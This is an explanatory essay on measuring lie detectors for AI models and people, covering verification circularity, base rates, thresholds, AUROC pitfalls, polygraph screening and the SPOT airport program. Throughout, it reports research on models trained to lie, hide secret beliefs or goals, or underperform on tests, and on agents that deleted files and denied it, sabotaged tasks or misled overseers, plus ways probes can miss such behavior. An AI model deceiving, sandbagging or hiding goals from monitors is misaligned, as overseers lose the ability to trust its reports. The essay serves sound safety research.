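These rules are clear enough to apply to thousands of examples, and when Claude Fable 5 checked the labels in their training data using a similar definition, the estimated error rate was 0.74 percent. That figure shows that the labels follow the definition, but not that the definition identifies beliefs. A model may treat "clear evidence" in a conversation as part of a story, and removing a pressure may change a belief as well as reveal one. Smith and colleagues also ask whether fiction should count as false, since nobody calls a novelist's sentences false statements.

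A model's written reasoning can show that a lie in a test is really a lie when the model plainly writes that it intends to deceive. But researchers who rely on written reasoning will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. They then can't tell whether a detector recognizes deception in general or only deception that the model has written about. Smith and colleagues consider the method useful for models of the time but a poor long-term solution, because later models may plan without writing the plan down.

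**Training a model to lie** doesn't reliably control what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any sense that it is false. Training it on documents that describe an invented fact as true doesn't guarantee that it will believe the fact either, so researchers have to check as they would for any other belief. If they also train the model to hide what it knows, they remove much of the evidence they would use to check.

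Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available models trained to lie or hide something. They found that none came with strong enough evidence of what the models believed to support confident claims about lie detectors. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One team said that its models, which were trained to do badly on tests, probably didn't think of themselves as doing badly.

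Asking the models isn't a reliable check. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, on which many of these models were built, falsely confessed in answer to 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. An auditor who believed such answers would label some honest models as liars. Cooney and colleagues' own models, whose reasoning they had checked for the hidden belief, did better on a further test. Those with a secret belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60 to 78 percent of new situations where it was relevant.

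Cases from real use are attractive because an agent's actions can be evidence of what it knew, as when it deletes a file and then denies doing so. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but warn that real cases have many possible explanations. For example, the agent may have lost track of its earlier steps or learned that confident reports earn better scores. They also thought it quite possible that models in 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite several incidents in which agents tried to mislead people while seeming to know that their overseers would object.

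Games are a compromise between real cases and scripted lies. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five settings, including a bluffing game and the sale of a used car, in which deception is useful but nobody tells the model to deceive. The researchers know the full state of each game, so they can label false claims and misleading advice automatically. However, a bluff in a game may be closer to play than to lying.

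Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test lie detectors with games, without labeling any individual statement. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and only one gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is giving useful information. The researchers would have to check that the detector hadn't just learned which role in the game requires lying, for instance by trying it on related games.

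### The circularity of proving a lie

To include a lie in a test, researchers must show that the model believed something other than what it said. Showing this is a form of lie detection, as Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues point out. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that somebody could already detect in at least one setting.

Suppose models tell 1,000 lies, and 400 of them leave a trace in the written reasoning. Researchers verify those 400 and discard the rest. If a new detector catches 90 percent of the verified lies but only 20 percent of the others, the researchers will report that it catches 90 percent, when it catches 480 of the 1,000, or 48 percent. Field studies of human lies have the same limitation when they depend on confessions.

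Researchers can verify a lie using one part of a model's output and test the detector on another. For example, they can use the model's reasoning to establish what it believes, then show the detector only the answer. This prevents the detector from relying on an admission in the reasoning, but the lie may still be unusually easy to detect. A model that writes down its secret may also represent the secret more clearly in its activations than a model that never mentions it. Cooney and colleagues say nobody yet knows to what extent lies that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect.

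The tests are still useful despite this problem. If a detector fails on well-verified lies, there is little reason to expect it to work on harder ones, and researchers can compare two detectors on the same lies. But they can't assume that a detector will catch the same share of lies in use as it does in a test.

### Does a useful detector need to settle belief?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". The weak hope is that a detector could help investigators find bad behavior, even if it responds to something that only tends to accompany lying.

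The weak hope needs much simpler labels. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' workplace test, another model labeled each of an agent's steps according to whether it advanced a harmful side task. Nobody had to establish what the agent believed. If a detector flags such a step in real use, an investigator can look at the files the agent changed, and a false alarm costs some time. (The agents in the test had instructions to carry out the side task, so it is less clear how well the detector would work on an agent that had chosen sabotage for itself.)

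Belief still matters when the behavior is ambiguous. A single harmful action might be a mistake that won't happen again, but evidence that the model knowingly pursued a hidden goal would give investigators reason to expect more harmful actions. Cooney and colleagues also think the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without getting caught. But they think a model could probably be trained to have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. A perfect lie detector would clear that model, because its denials would be sincere.

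## Which accuracy figures to trust

On the Bird Labs denials, the best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built caught about 94 percent of lies and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of honest statements. Even with those rates, about 97 percent of a detector's accusations would be false if only 10 of every 10,000 statements were lies.

Whether a published accuracy figure will hold up in a real setting depends on how common lies are in that setting, when the researchers set the threshold for flagging a lie, what data they held out of training, where their labels came from, and what a trivial method would have scored on the same test.

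### How common are lies?

If a company runs this detector on 10,000 statements, 10 of which are lies, it will on average catch 9.4 of the lies. It will also flag 3 percent of the 9,990 honest statements, or about 300. Of the roughly 309 flagged statements, 3 percent will be lies.

A detector that catches only 73 percent of lies but has a false-positive rate of 1 percent will flag about 7 lies and 100 honest statements, so about 7 percent of its flags are lies. It misses more lies than the first detector, but each of its flags is more than twice as likely to be right.

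A flag multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by the share of lies caught divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is about 31 for the first detector and 73 for the second. The odds here start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to about 31 to 999 or 73 to 999, and a flagged statement is still very unlikely to be a lie.

| Share of statements that are lies | Flags that are right (94% caught, 3% false positives) | Flags that are right (73% caught, 1% false positives) |
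| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 78% | 89% |
| 1% | 24% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% |

Researchers often test detectors on about equal numbers of lies and truths, as in the top row. Anyone who screens employees or monitors a mostly honest AI system probably sees a much smaller share of lies, closer to that in the bottom row.

In the bottom row, the first detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 3 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of its flags to be right. A small test can't confirm a rate that low. If a detector flags none of 200 honest statements, we can be 95 percent confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 1.5 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 honest statements with no false alarms.

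A low false alarm rate per step can still mean a high rate per task. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on AI agents, they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless steps. If errors on different steps were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Errors within a task probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but a company would still need to know the rate per task.

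### Screening employees with a polygraph

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example, in which a government agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The polygraph has an "accuracy index" (another name for AUROC) of 0.90, which is better than the council thought a real one could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
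| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| High enough to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the low threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it finds. With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses most of the spies. An agency that skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would classify 99.9 percent of employees correctly.

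In the 57 studies the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy, polygraphs distinguished lies from truths well above chance, though far from perfectly. To show the range, the council plotted results from 52 sets of laboratory data alongside curves with accuracy indexes of 0.81 and 0.91.

But those studies asked about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and people know whether they took part in them. Screening questions are vaguer. An honest employee may be unsure whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. The council therefore expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening than in the studies.

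The council advised that, if agencies screen with polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors also screen for disease with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate second test for people who screen positive. The council knew of no such test to follow a polygraph. A company that monitors AI agents is often better off because it can check a suspicious report against the record of what the agent did.

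### Watching passengers at airports

In the airport program SPOT, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration watched passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. They gave points for each sign and pulled aside anyone whose total was high enough. They assessed the average passenger in less than 30 seconds. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Aviation Security* (2013), the program had cost about $900 million since 2007.

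GAO counted what happened at 49 airports over two years:

| Outcome | Passengers | Share of those pulled aside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulled aside for questioning and a search | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Referred to police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Arrested | 365 | 0.6% |

The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared cash, so even an arrest did not show that officers had found a threat to a flight. Nobody knows how many dangerous passengers there were, so nobody can calculate what share of them the officers caught.

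A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security had been much more favorable, finding that SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of "high-risk." GAO judged the result inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and might have searched them less carefully.

The scoring also favored SPOT. Passengers chosen for their behavior already had many of the points needed for a referral to police, while randomly chosen passengers started at or near zero. Police could arrest only the people officers referred, so SPOT could have produced more arrests even if the behavior indicated nothing. The department disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its recommendation to limit the program's funding.

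Even if the figure of 52 were correct, we could learn little from it without a base rate. If one passenger in a million is dangerous, a method that is 52 times better than random selection finds one dangerous passenger for about every 19,000 people it picks out.

### How a probe's 96 percent became 73

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 probe appeared to catch at least 96 percent of lies in a role-playing test at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. But the threshold was too low, and with the correct one, the same probe caught 73.2 percent.

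A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and only 1 percent of ordinary, harmless replies should exceed the threshold. The published code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and chose a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceeded.

Cooney and colleagues found this when they rebuilt the probe and could match the published result only by copying the apparent mistake. They say one might not expect it to matter much.

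A threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceed can flag more than 1 percent of replies. In an invented example, 98 replies have 100 tokens each, and every token scores between −1 and 1. Two more replies have five tokens each, with average scores of 4 and 6. These short replies contribute only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the threshold must be below 1. Both of their averages are above it, so the detector flags at least two of the 100 replies instead of one. To flag only one, the threshold would have to rise to at least 4, and the detector would then miss every lie that scored between 1 and 4.

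Different reply lengths are only one possible explanation for the error in the real probe. But the correction reduced the share of lies caught, so it must have raised the threshold. The 96 percent figure therefore came with a false alarm rate above the stated 1 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

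Mistakes of this kind can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked a safety filter for AI agents with a reported false-positive rate of 50 percent. A direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5 percent. The original software had estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between two other thresholds instead of counting.

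### Why a high AUROC can go with bad decisions

Neither mistake affected AUROC, because it measures only how often a lie scores higher than a truth. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still have a bad threshold.

Suppose a detector gives three honest statements scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three lies scores of 4, 5 and 6. Its AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 3.5 separates the two groups perfectly. If someone then uses it on another model where every score is 3 points higher, the lies still all score above the honest statements, so the AUROC is still 1.0. But every statement is now above 3.5, so the detector labels them all as lies, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50 percent.

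Something like this seems to have happened in Aletheia's Quest. EleutherAI's table of results lists one of the organizers' probes with an AUROC of 0.85 on Qwen's answers in the Iris dataset but a balanced accuracy of exactly 50 percent. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a well-chosen threshold would have given about 77 percent.

A second problem is that AUROC covers every possible false-positive rate, including rates that nobody would tolerate. Imagine two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90:

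- One gives 80 percent of lies a higher score than any truth, but can't distinguish the other lies from truths at all. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it catches about 80 percent of lies.
- The other gives 10 percent of truths a higher score than any lie, and scores all other truths below every lie. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it catches no lies.

Real detectors are less extreme, but two with nearly the same AUROC can still perform very differently at a strict threshold. In two sets of simulated agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC only 0.010 and 0.004 higher than the best text monitor's. But with the largest Qwen model and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, one of their probes flagged a larger share of the steps agents took after starting their harmful task than a text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

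For those figures, the researchers set each detector's threshold on the same harmless steps they used to test it. This is fair for comparing detectors, but a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing new tasks, and could easily get more than 1 percent false alarms on them.

### What did the researchers hold out?

Researchers often say they tested a detector on "held-out" data, which may mean only that the test statements were not in the training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models that were judging whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. No statement appeared in both the training and the test data, and the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 with the most data and access.

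The average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from the probes' training data. For example, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47) when the models chose a wrong answer after the user announced a harmful purpose. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned, in part, to recognize the instruction to lie.

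So the 0.99 is good evidence about new statements of the same kind, but weak evidence about new kinds of lies. Likewise, a test on new speakers is weak evidence of accuracy in a new setting.

### What would a trivial method score?

Goyal and colleagues also trained a much cruder detector on little more than the number of words in each question and reply. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Using the models' internals therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma.

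The trivial method is sometimes a rule that has nothing to do with lying, such as guessing from a speaker's sex in the courtroom clips. GAO describes a study of a program similar to SPOT in another country, in which officials wanted to question passengers picked for their behavior more often than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behavior with people who looked like them. The researchers concluded that the program's apparent success was more the result of profiling.

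### Where did the labels come from?

Courts and language models can mislabel statements, and sometimes the detector influences the labels. If a suspect fails a polygraph test, faces tougher questioning and confesses, the confession counts as proof that the polygraph was right. A guilty suspect who passes may never face those questions, so his case never enters the data as an error. The National Research Council warned that such cases were likely to make polygraphs look more accurate in field studies than they are. SPOT's arrests had a similar problem, because they depended on which passengers officers referred to police.

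Even a few random labeling errors make very low false-positive rates impossible to check. Suppose 0.74 percent of the "honest" statements in a test were really lies, the same error rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated for their training labels. A perfect detector would flag those lies and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74 percent, so nobody could use that test to show that a detector had reached 0.1 percent.

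### How much could be luck?

A test on a limited number of cases gives only an estimate of accuracy. For a measured accuracy p on n independent cases, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

DecepGPT scored 88 percent on the 121 courtroom clips, and the 95 percent confidence interval for a sample of that size is about 82 to 94 percent.

But those clips show only 56 people, and clips of the same person are not independent. If the program always got either all of a speaker's clips right or all of them wrong, the test would effectively have 56 cases, and the margin would be about 9 points, giving a range of 79 to 97 percent. The appropriate margin is probably between 9 points and the smaller margin that assumes the clips are independent.

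In tests of AI systems, each model counts as one speaker. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on hidden goals come from eight versions of a single Qwen model. Thousands more denials from those eight would make the accuracy figure for them more precise, but we would still know little about how well the probe would work on Gemma or Claude.

A margin of error also doesn't correct for a badly designed test. The overfitted SCAN result from Kleinberg and colleagues had a 95 percent range of 55 to 68 percent, which wrongly seemed to rule out chance.

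### Headline figures and stricter tests

| Method | Headline figure | Stricter figure | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN checklist (Kleinberg and colleagues) | 61.5% accuracy | 51.3% | Tested on statements not used to fit the formula |
| Combined human cues (Hartwig and Bond) | about 73% accuracy | about 68% | Calculated correction for overfitting |
| DecepGPT (Huang and colleagues) | 88% accuracy | 60% | Tested on recordings from unfamiliar datasets |
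| Transcript classifier (philosophybear) | 94% accuracy | 75% | Judged one statement without labeled examples from the speaker |
| Organizers' text-only judge in Aletheia's Quest (EleutherAI) | AUROC 0.96 | 0.56 | Harder dataset |
| Fine-tuned Gemma detectors (Hopkins and colleagues) | AUROC 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 | New kinds of lie |
| Probes on four models (Goyal and colleagues) | AUROC 0.99 | 0.67 | New kinds of lie |
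| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 96% of lies caught at 1% false positives | 73.2% | Threshold corrected |
| Same type of probe (Cooney and colleagues) | 85% balanced accuracy | 52% | Models trained to lie |
| Axial probe (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 94% of lies caught at 2% false positives | median of 37% | Seven other hidden behaviors |

For most purposes, the stricter figure is the better guide, but it isn't a method's true accuracy, because some of these tests are harder than a particular user would need and none reproduces real use exactly. The sizes of the drops aren't comparable, because the measures and the changes made differ from row to row.

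### Choosing cases to review

Even a detector whose flags are mostly wrong can save investigators a lot of work. If 10 of 10,000 statements are lies and investigators can check only about 300, a random selection will contain an average of 0.3 lies. The detector that catches 94 percent of lies at a 3 percent false-positive rate would flag about 309 statements, including about nine of the lies. Checking all 309 would take about 52 hours at ten minutes each.

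Much weaker detectors can help too. Two of the Institute's probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to lie. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the top 3 percent of scores from such a probe would include about two of the ten lies, roughly six times as many as a random selection would. Results like these are enough for what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools.

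AUROC is a reasonable figure for this use, but the share of lies among the cases investigators have time to read is better. Investigators also need to check flags with a method that doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. Suppose a second detector also flags 94 percent of lies and 3 percent of honest statements, but makes independent errors. If it examines the first detector's 309 flags, it will keep about nine lies and nine honest statements, so half of the remaining flags will be right. If it makes the same errors as the first, it will remove none of the false alarms.

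### Accusing someone

None of the accuracy figures in the table is high enough to justify accusing a person on a detector's result alone. At the 68 percent estimated for combined human cues, about a third of accusations would be wrong even if half of the suspects were lying. If only one statement in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 94 percent of lies could wrongly flag only about 1 in 20,000 honest statements if 95 percent of its accusations were to be right.

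Police don't choose suspects at random. If other evidence suggests that half of them are lying, the detector that flags 94 percent of liars and 3 percent of honest people would be right about 97 percent of the time when it flags a suspect. But its false-positive rate might be much higher among innocent suspects than among the honest people in the original test. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people who are believed to be guilty, or who belong to a stigmatized group, may react to a polygraph the way liars are expected to. A false-positive rate is therefore useful for judging accusations only if researchers measured it on innocent people in the same position as the accused.

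### Claiming that a model is honest

To support a claim of honesty, a detector must miss very few lies. Suppose auditors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies having one, and a detector with a 2 percent false-positive rate doesn't flag the denial. If the detector catches 37 percent of such lies, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 14 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the standard in Cooney and colleagues' example of a strong claim, the detector would have to catch about 79 percent of them.

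The 94 percent from the Bird Labs test is above that, but the auditors would need to know that it also applies to the model they are testing, whose goal, if it has one, is unknown. Results on the other seven hidden behaviors show how much lower accuracy can be. Asking the model ten times wouldn't help much, since a detector that can't recognize a particular lie will probably miss it every time.

No published figure yet supports such a claim. Even on lies that models were instructed to tell, the best single-layer detector that did not read written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 91 percent on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable open models. Cooney and colleagues consider that too low. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and they think stronger claims may require tests in which one team trains a model to evade detection while another tries to catch its lies.

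Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that a probe may detect nothing wrong in tests before a model's release if the model misbehaves only when it adopts a certain persona and the auditors' questions don't bring that persona out.
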